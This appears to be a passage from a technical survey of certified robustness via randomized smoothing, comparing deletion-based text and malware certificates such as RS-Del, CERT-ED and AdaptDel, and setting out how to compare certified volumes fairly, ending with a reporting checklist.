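Deletions alone are enough to certify all three kinds of edit. Suppose an attacker substitutes r tokens. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes all r of the changed positions, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as if the attacker had done nothing. The attack can therefore lower the winning class's probability p_A by at most 1 − p^r. In the binary case, the class still wins if

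p_A − (1 − p^r) > ½,

so the certified radius is the largest whole number r with

r ≤ log(3/2 − p_A) / log p.

For p = 0.9 and p_A = 0.98, the radius is 6 edits. The same radius holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, because substitutions are the worst case. Even if p_A = 1, the radius cannot exceed log(½)/log p, which allows 3 edits at p = 0.8, 6 at p = 0.9 and 13 at p = 0.95.

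An attacker who can only delete tokens is much weaker, and with the same p and p_A the classifier withstands 30 deletions. The tables in both papers list this case under insertions because they count the edits from the neighbouring text back to the certified one. A text of 100 different tokens has about 5 × 10²⁵ versions with up to 30 deletions and, with a vocabulary of 30,000, about 9 × 10³⁵ versions with up to 6 substitutions. If the tokens are bytes, which have only 256 possible values, the second number falls to 3 × 10²³ and the deletion region becomes the larger one. The choice of vocabulary can therefore change which region is larger, whereas rescaling pixel values never changes a ranking by volume.

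Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, where the inputs are program files and the tokens are bytes. The base classifier was MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. RS-Del reached a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes, using around a thousand model queries per file. They note that checking every altered file by brute force would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries.

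That number matches 256¹²⁸, the number of ways to fill 128 fixed positions with bytes. But the attacker can also choose the positions, so in a file of a million bytes, substitutions alone would give about 10⁸⁶⁰ altered files.

For a detector that decides by simple majority, a radius of 128 requires a deletion probability p of at least 0.9946, so the base classifier receives on average at most 5,400 bytes of a million-byte file. RS-Del lets the user set uneven thresholds, which can enlarge the radius for malicious files but reduce it for harmless ones.

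### CERT-ED and RanMASK

CERT-ED extends the certificate to more than two classes and applies it to text. Huang and colleagues compared it with RanMASK, which masks a fixed share of the words and certifies a Hamming radius. Both methods used RoBERTa, with 4,000 samples per certificate and 95% confidence. The five tasks were topic classification (AG-News), film reviews (IMDB), spam detection (SpamAssassin) and two kinds of unreliable news (LUN and SatNews). The next table gives the results at the deletion or masking rate that Huang and colleagues highlight for each data set. The last two columns are base-10 logarithms of the median count.

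| Data set | Rate | Accuracy, RanMASK | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius, RanMASK | Median radius, CERT-ED | Log-count, RanMASK | Log-count, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 80% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 | 12.25 | 12.65 |
| IMDB | 90% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 | 14.02 | 14.49 |
| SpamAssassin | 90% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 | 37.49 | 38.66 |
| LUN | 90% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 | 34.51 | 37.94 |
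| SatNews | 95% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 | 47.09 | 54.76 |

The counts for RanMASK are exact, and those for CERT-ED are lower bounds. CERT-ED has the larger count on every data set, but at equal radii part of the difference comes from its wider set of edits. At radius 2, the factor r + 1 adds 0.48 to the logarithm, which is the whole difference on IMDB.

SatNews shows this more clearly because its texts have similar lengths. At a rate of 80%, both methods have a median radius of 2. In the second-shortest quarter of the texts, which average 385 words, the median log-counts are 14.28 and 14.76, close to the 14.27 and 14.75 that the formulas give for radius 2.

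An edit-distance ball contains the Hamming ball of the same radius, but the extra coverage helps only against attackers who can insert or delete words. Counting certified sequences also gives this extra coverage little weight. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, a Hamming ball of radius 3 has over 200,000 times as many sequences as an edit-distance ball of radius 2, yet it covers no insertions.

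Some certificates that address insertions and deletions cover no edit-distance ball. Text-CRS, an earlier method, allows limited reordering of words along with changes to the numerical vectors that represent them. Huang and colleagues show that for texts of more than two words, Text-CRS does not guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary insertion or deletion. For example, deleting the first of 100 words moves the other 99 forward by one place each and the empty slot back by 99, a total of 198 places, but the certificate allows at most 100.

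A larger count did not always mean higher accuracy under real attacks. On IMDB, CERT-ED had a larger median count than RanMASK at a rate of 90%, but its accuracy under BAE-I, an attack that inserts words, was 71.1%, compared with 81.9% for RanMASK. Huang and colleagues attribute such results to their time limit of ten minutes per attack, which allowed more queries against CERT-ED because it runs about three times faster. CERT-ED did better on all five data sets against attacks that only substitute words or alter characters.

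### Where AdaptDel's 30 orders of magnitude come from

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and remain recognizable. *AdaptDel*, by four of the researchers behind CERT-ED, therefore makes the deletion rate depend on the length of the text:

p = max(p_min, 1 − m/n),

where n is the number of words and m is the average number of words that remain in a long text. For SpamAssassin, with p_min = 0.9 and m = 23, a 460-word email loses 95% of its words on average. A variant, AdaptDel+, divides the texts into groups by length and searches for the best m in each group.

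An attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate, so the RS-Del argument is no longer enough. The new proof bounds the class probabilities when the original and altered texts have different rates. Because the rate depends only on length, the program doesn't need to examine every altered text. For each radius, it checks every way to divide the edits among insertions, deletions and substitutions, and stops when the guarantee fails.

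The abstract claims an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median count over the best earlier certificates. This figure comes from comparing AdaptDel+ with CERT-ED at 90% deletion. The median log-count rises from 38.66 to 72.74 on SpamAssassin (34 orders of magnitude) and from 37.68 to 66.90 on LUN (29 orders). For texts of these lengths, that corresponds to five or six more certified edits.

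But with 90% deletion, no text can have a certified radius above 6, and the median radii of CERT-ED on both data sets are already at that limit. The CERT-ED paper also reports results for 95% deletion, which are much closer to those of AdaptDel+. Each cell gives the median log-count, with accuracy on unaltered texts in brackets:

| Data set | CERT-ED, 90% | CERT-ED, 95% | AdaptDel, at least 95% | AdaptDel+ |
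|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 14.5 (88.3%) | 21.2 (85.6%) | 20.9 (85.3%) | 14.0 (88.1%) |
| SpamAssassin | 38.7 (97.8%) | 67.0 (97.8%) | 69.8 (97.7%) | 72.7 (96.9%) |
| LUN | 37.7 (98.2%) | 61.4 (96.1%) | 65.7 (96.2%) | 66.9 (95.1%) |

Compared with CERT-ED at a 95% deletion rate, AdaptDel+ gains only 5.7 orders of magnitude on SpamAssassin and 5.5 on LUN, or about one edit, and its accuracy is about one percentage point lower. Most of the claimed improvement therefore comes from deleting more words, which CERT-ED can also do. Raising CERT-ED's deletion rate to 99% increases its log-count on SpamAssassin to 152.8, far above that of AdaptDel+, but lowers its accuracy to 84.2%.

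Adapting the deletion rate to input length helps somewhat. With a minimum rate of 95%, AdaptDel gains 2.8 orders of magnitude over CERT-ED on SpamAssassin and 4.3 on LUN at nearly the same accuracy, but it gains nothing on IMDB. The two methods performed similarly under five real attacks on 200 texts from each of these three data sets.

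## Setting up a fair comparison between smoothed classifiers

AdaptDel's lead over CERT-ED came mostly from deleting more words, which CERT-ED could also have done. Volume comparisons on images can mislead in the same way, because a difference in units, noise or sample count can shift a log-volume by hundreds. The steps below remove such differences.

### Use the same inputs and units

All methods should classify images of the same size, with the same range for every coordinate. Suppose two programs both add noise with σ = 0.25, but one scales colour values to [0, 1] and the other to [−1, 1]. The second program's noise is half as strong relative to the image, so its classifier has an easier task. On CIFAR-10, the same region also has a volume 2^3072 times larger in the second program's units, a difference of 925 orders of magnitude.

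Errors of this kind can be recognized by dividing an unexplained gap between two log-volumes by d and raising 10 to the result. If the answer is close to 2 or 255, one program probably uses a different scale or omits a factor.

A fair comparison also handles the input cube the same way for every certified region. If only some of the regions can be restricted to the cube, the full volumes of the others are upper bounds on their volumes inside it.

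### Label each number as exact or as a bound

What a comparison can establish depends on the kind of number on each side:

| Figure for A | Figure for B | If A's figure is larger | If A's figure is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | A certifies more | B certifies more |
| Lower bound | Exact | A certifies more | Undecided |
| Lower bound | Upper bound | A certifies more | Undecided |
| Upper bound | Exact | Undecided | B certifies more |
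| Lower bound | Lower bound | Undecided | Undecided |
| Upper bound | Upper bound | Undecided | Undecided |

"Exact" refers to the certified region, not to everything on which the classifier keeps its prediction.

Some published radii are only estimates, which can be too large or too small. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) compares radii predicted by a model with radii obtained by sampling. The predicted radius was too large for 19% to 23% of test inputs, depending on the network and noise level, and the average error on these inputs was 27% to 37%. In 3,072 dimensions, a radius that is 30% too large overstates the volume by 350 orders of magnitude. Underestimates on other inputs don't make up for this, because each certificate has to hold at its own input. Predicted radii can help in choosing settings, but they should not be used in a table of certified volumes.

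### Give every method its largest valid region

A method can look weak if the comparison measures only part of the region it certifies. With Gaussian noise, the volume should be that of the whole ℓ2 ball, not just the cube inside it. For projected smoothing, the bound should use the best radius up to R. If the noise depends on the input, though, only the region that passes the validity check counts.

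The radius formula also affects the comparison. As Delattre and colleagues note, the formula that uses only p_A never gives a larger radius than the one that also uses the runner-up's probability p_B. If both probabilities are known exactly, with p_A = 0.98 and p_B = 0.01, the second formula gives a radius 6.6% larger, which adds 86 orders of magnitude to the certified volume on CIFAR-10. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, it triples the radius and adds almost 1,480 orders of magnitude. If one method uses p_B, its competitors should too, with confidence bounds that hold for all the classes involved.

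Comparing each image's equivalent radius with its worst-case ℓ2 radius is a quick way to catch many mistakes at this stage. If a table lists a smaller equivalent radius, one of the two numbers is wrong.

### Tune the noise on one grid

At a fixed p_A, doubling σ doubles a Gaussian radius and increases the certified volume by about 925 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10. But more noise usually lowers p_A, so the best noise level depends on the method and has to be found by search. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that the average certified radius rises with σ up to a point between 0.5 and 1 and then falls. With too much noise, the region that the smoothed classifier assigns to a class shrinks and eventually vanishes.

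Results that Sun and colleagues report for networks trained with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. The log-volumes here are derived from the radii, and the other columns give certified accuracy:

| Radius | Log-volume | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 81.3% | 68.7% | 51.5% |
| 0.25 | −5,315 | 66.7% | 57.6% | 44.1% |
| 0.5 | −4,390 | 50.0% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
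| 0.75 | −3,849 | 32.4% | 34.0% | 29.4% |
| 1 | −3,466 | 0% | 23.7% | 23.8% |
| 1.5 | −2,925 | 0% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| 2 | −2,541 | 0% | 0% | 6.0% |
| Average radius | | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 |

No single noise level is best at every radius. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend reporting, at each radius, the best certified accuracy over all noise levels. This shows what a training method can achieve when the user knows the required radius in advance. However, no single classifier achieves the whole combined curve, so the curve for each noise level should also be reported.

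If a method does best at the end of the grid of noise levels, the grid is too short to establish its best level. For SmoothAdv, the average radius rises from 0.544 at σ = 0.25 to 0.684 at 0.5 and 0.790 at 1, so its best noise level may lie above 1. SmoothAdv leads Gaussian training by 0.058 at σ = 0.25, but by 0.228 when each method is evaluated at its best σ on this grid.

The search should use images outside the test set and put similar effort into each method. Pfrommer and colleagues tuned most methods on 500 test images but ANCER on only 100, because it took so much computation. A simple way to keep the search from trading accuracy for volume is to set a minimum accuracy beforehand and choose the noise level with the largest median volume among those that meet it.

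Results also vary between training runs. Sun and colleagues trained their method three times at σ = 0.25 and got an average radius of 0.5613 with a standard deviation of 0.0022, or 0.4%. If a median radius varied by the same percentage, the log-volume would vary by about 5 on CIFAR-10, so a lead of a few orders of magnitude in volume can come from the random seed.

### Match the sample count and the confidence

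Suppose all N noisy copies of an image vote for class A. If the true probability were α^(1/N), a unanimous vote would happen with probability α, so α^(1/N) is the lower confidence bound on p_A. The largest certifiable radius is then σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), however robust the classifier is:

| Samples N | α | Largest radius | Log-volume compared with the usual setting, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 3.20σ | −234 |
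| 100,000 | 0.001 | 3.81σ | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 4.01σ | +69 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 4.35σ | +175 |

A tenfold increase in samples can add 175 orders of magnitude to the certified volume without any change to the classifier. For an image on which 98% of the noisy copies agree, the same increase adds only about 12. Unequal sample counts therefore favour the method with more samples, especially on its easiest images.

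Dividing the largest radius in a published plot by σ helps estimate the sample count. A curve for Gaussian smoothing at α = 0.001 that extends past 3.81σ must come from more than 100,000 samples.

Tuning with fewer samples than the final run can also lead to a poor choice of noise level. Pfrommer and colleagues certified with a hundred times as many samples as they used for tuning, which raises the largest possible log-volume of a ball by 409. At the lower count, a high noise level can look better than it should because it raises this maximum, which the extra samples in the final run would have raised anyway.

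Sun and colleagues offer a way to convert between published results that used different sample counts, without running the network again. It starts from the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with many samples. In their example, certifying radius 0.5 at σ = 1 with only 100 samples and α = 0.01 requires p_A to be at least 0.81. Their model reaches this value on 31.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so that is the expected certified accuracy. It rises to 36.5% with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001.

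### From certificates to a curve and a median

A curve of certified accuracy against log-volume shows results for the whole test set. If one method's curve is higher everywhere, no reasonable summary statistic will rank that method lower. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the summary statistic, so the choice of statistic needs a justification.

The mean of the raw volumes is useless in high dimensions because the largest volume determines it almost entirely. On CIFAR-10, a ball of radius 0.52 has 10^52 times the volume of one of radius 0.50. The mean over 500 images is at least 1/500 of the largest volume. That is a gap of at most 2.7 orders of magnitude, which changes the equivalent radius by at most 0.2%.

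Averaging the log-volumes avoids this, but an image without a certificate has volume zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Researchers therefore often take the median over only the correctly classified images. Misclassifying difficult images can then raise a classifier's median.

Suppose classifier A certifies 90 of 100 images, with radii from 0.01 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01. Classifier B certifies the same radii as A from 0.31 to 0.90 but misclassifies the 30 images that A certifies at 0.30 or less. A does at least as well as B on every image. Yet the median radius over correctly classified images is 0.455 for A and 0.605 for B, and on CIFAR-10 a ball with B's median radius has a volume 380 orders of magnitude larger than one with A's. Over all 100 images, with failures counted as zero, both medians are 0.405.

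The median over all images is the better default when accuracies differ, although it is zero for any classifier that certifies fewer than half the images. It also doesn't reflect how small the regions below the median are, so it needs to appear alongside the curve. Another option is to compare the two classifiers' regions image by image where both are correct, and to report separately how many images only one of them gets right.

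Errors and abstentions both count as zero volume. A classifier can have a large region around an image it confidently misclassifies, but that region certifies the wrong label. A comparison should still count errors and abstentions separately, because a user can see an abstention and send the image to a person, while an error goes unnoticed.

### Which objections to the average radius apply to volume

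Sun and colleagues argue against the average certified radius because of both the steepness of Φ⁻¹ and the way papers have used the metric. They surveyed 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that customized the base model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of the ten relied on the average radius alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Sun and colleagues also show that training can raise the average radius by neglecting hard images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, MACER has an average radius of 0.760, compared with 0.534 for Gaussian training, but its accuracy at radius zero is 39.5% rather than 51.5%. To test whether neglecting hard images is enough, they built a training method that does so deliberately. It discards images with low p_A partway through training, samples easy images more often and searches for noise that still fools the network on them.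 At σ = 1, it discarded 42% of the CIFAR-10 training images and reached an average radius of 0.844, compared with 0.815 for the best earlier method. At σ = 0.25, it led by 0.564 to 0.562 in a single run, which is within the variation between training runs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that newer training methods have made real progress at large radii.

Whether easy images also dominate a comparison of volumes depends on the summary:

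- **Average equivalent radius.** For balls, this is the average certified radius, so the objection applies in full. It also applies to the average proxy radius that Eiras and colleagues report for ellipsoids.
- **Mean log-volume.** The bias reverses. On CIFAR-10, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 379 to an image's log-volume, while raising it from 0.51 to 0.6 adds 3,086. Images that barely receive a certificate therefore dominate.
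- **Median log-volume.** Further gains on images already above the median have no effect, but neither do losses on images that stay below it.

Like the radius, the certified volume depends on the sample count. Suppose one classifier uses σ = 0.25 and has a unanimous vote on its median image, while another uses σ = 0.48 and has 98% agreement. With 100,000 samples, their radii are 0.953 and 0.973, so the second has more volume. With a million samples, the radii are 1.087 and 0.982, so the first has more.

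The proposed replacement, the distribution of p_A, can only compare methods that use the same noise. The distribution of log-volumes serves the same purpose when the noise differs, but unlike the distribution of p_A, it has to be recomputed for each sample count.

### Why accuracy must stand beside volume

If a classifier labels every image "cat", its certified region around every image contains the whole input cube, and proving this requires no samples. The log-volume is therefore 0, the highest possible value inside the cube.

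Ordinary smoothing gives the same result for a classifier that always predicts "cat". It labels every noisy copy "cat" at any noise level, so with 100,000 samples and σ = 14.6, the certified radius is 55.6. The longest diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube is 55.4, so this ball covers every feasible image. Accuracy is only 10%, because one test image in ten is a cat, but a median over correctly classified images would rank this classifier above every method in the published comparison.

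Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for the average radius, showing that some constant classifier can exceed any given value with enough samples. For a data set with K equally common classes, a constant classifier's average radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N))/K. With ten classes, σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 samples, this is 0.38. Matching the 0.534 achieved by Gaussian training would take about 150 million samples per image. It is far easier to increase the average by raising the noise, since noise does not reduce a constant classifier's accuracy. At σ = 2.3, its average is 0.88, higher than every result that Sun and colleagues list for CIFAR-10.

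On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier is easy to recognize from a curve of certified accuracy against volume, because its accuracy is 10% at every volume. Overall accuracy is a weaker safeguard when one class is common. If 90% of the test inputs are harmless, a detector that always answers "harmless" is 90% accurate and certifies the whole cube for most inputs, so it ranks first even by the median volume over all inputs. A comparison on such data needs the accuracy for each class, and the constant classifier is a useful baseline.

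### A worked example

This invented comparison uses seven CIFAR-10 images. The ball method adds noise with σ = 0.25 to every coordinate, and the ellipsoid method adds noise with a scale of 0.2 to half of the coordinates and 0.4 to the other half. Each method uses the same noise for every image, so its certificates are valid without a memory. Both methods use 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. The volumes are exact and measure the full certified regions.

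With z = Φ⁻¹(p_A), the ball's radius is 0.25z. The ellipsoid's half-axes are 0.2z and 0.4z, so its worst-case radius is 0.2z and its equivalent radius is √(0.2 × 0.4) × z ≈ 0.283z. Applying this to the lower bounds on p_A gives:

| Image | Ball, bound on p_A | Ball, radius | Ellipsoid, bound on p_A | Ellipsoid, worst-case radius | Ellipsoid, equivalent radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 0.99993 | 0.76 | 1.08 |
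| 2 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.13 | Wrong class | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Abstains | 0 | Abstains | 0 | 0 |

These are the results over all seven images, with failures counted as zero:

| | Ball | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, abstained | 6, 0, 1 | 5, 1, 1 |
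| Median worst-case radius | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Median equivalent radius | 0.41 | 0.47 |

The ellipsoid method's median certified volume is 165 orders of magnitude larger than the ball method's, but the ball method has the larger worst-case radius on every image it certifies. Excluding each method's failures from its median would raise the ellipsoid method's lead to 195 orders of magnitude, because the ball method's smallest region is on an image that the ellipsoid method gets wrong. That image would then lower the ball method's median but not count against the ellipsoid method. On the five images that both methods get right, neither method's region contains the other's.

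A fair comparison should check whether the ball method trails in volume only because it has too little noise. If the votes stayed the same, raising σ to 0.283 would give it the ellipsoid method's median volume and a much larger worst-case radius. But suppose a new run at this σ lowers the bound for image 4 to 0.93, and image 4 remains the median. The ball's radius there is then 0.42, and the ellipsoid method's median volume is still 145 orders of magnitude larger. In that case, the unequal noise adds volume that this increase in σ does not provide.

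The ball method is better against an attacker who can make any change up to a given Euclidean length. The ellipsoid method may be better if attacks mostly change the half of the coordinates with more noise, since on image 4 it certifies changes of up to 0.66 confined to those coordinates. The methods' accuracy differs by one image out of seven, which is too small a difference to matter. Even with 500 images and an accuracy of 87%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

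### Reporting checklist

- The input size, the range of each coordinate, and whether the volumes include infeasible inputs.
- For each method, whether the volume is exact or a bound, which radius formula it uses, and why the certificate holds for the system in use.
- The grid of noise levels, the images used for tuning, the chosen level and the number of training runs.
- The number of noise samples, the value of α and the number of test images.
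- The shares of correct, wrong and abstained predictions, with accuracy by class if some classes are rare.
- Curves of certified accuracy against log-volume and against worst-case radius.
- The median equivalent radius and median worst-case radius over all test images, with failures counted as zero.
- The number of images on which one method's region contains the other's.
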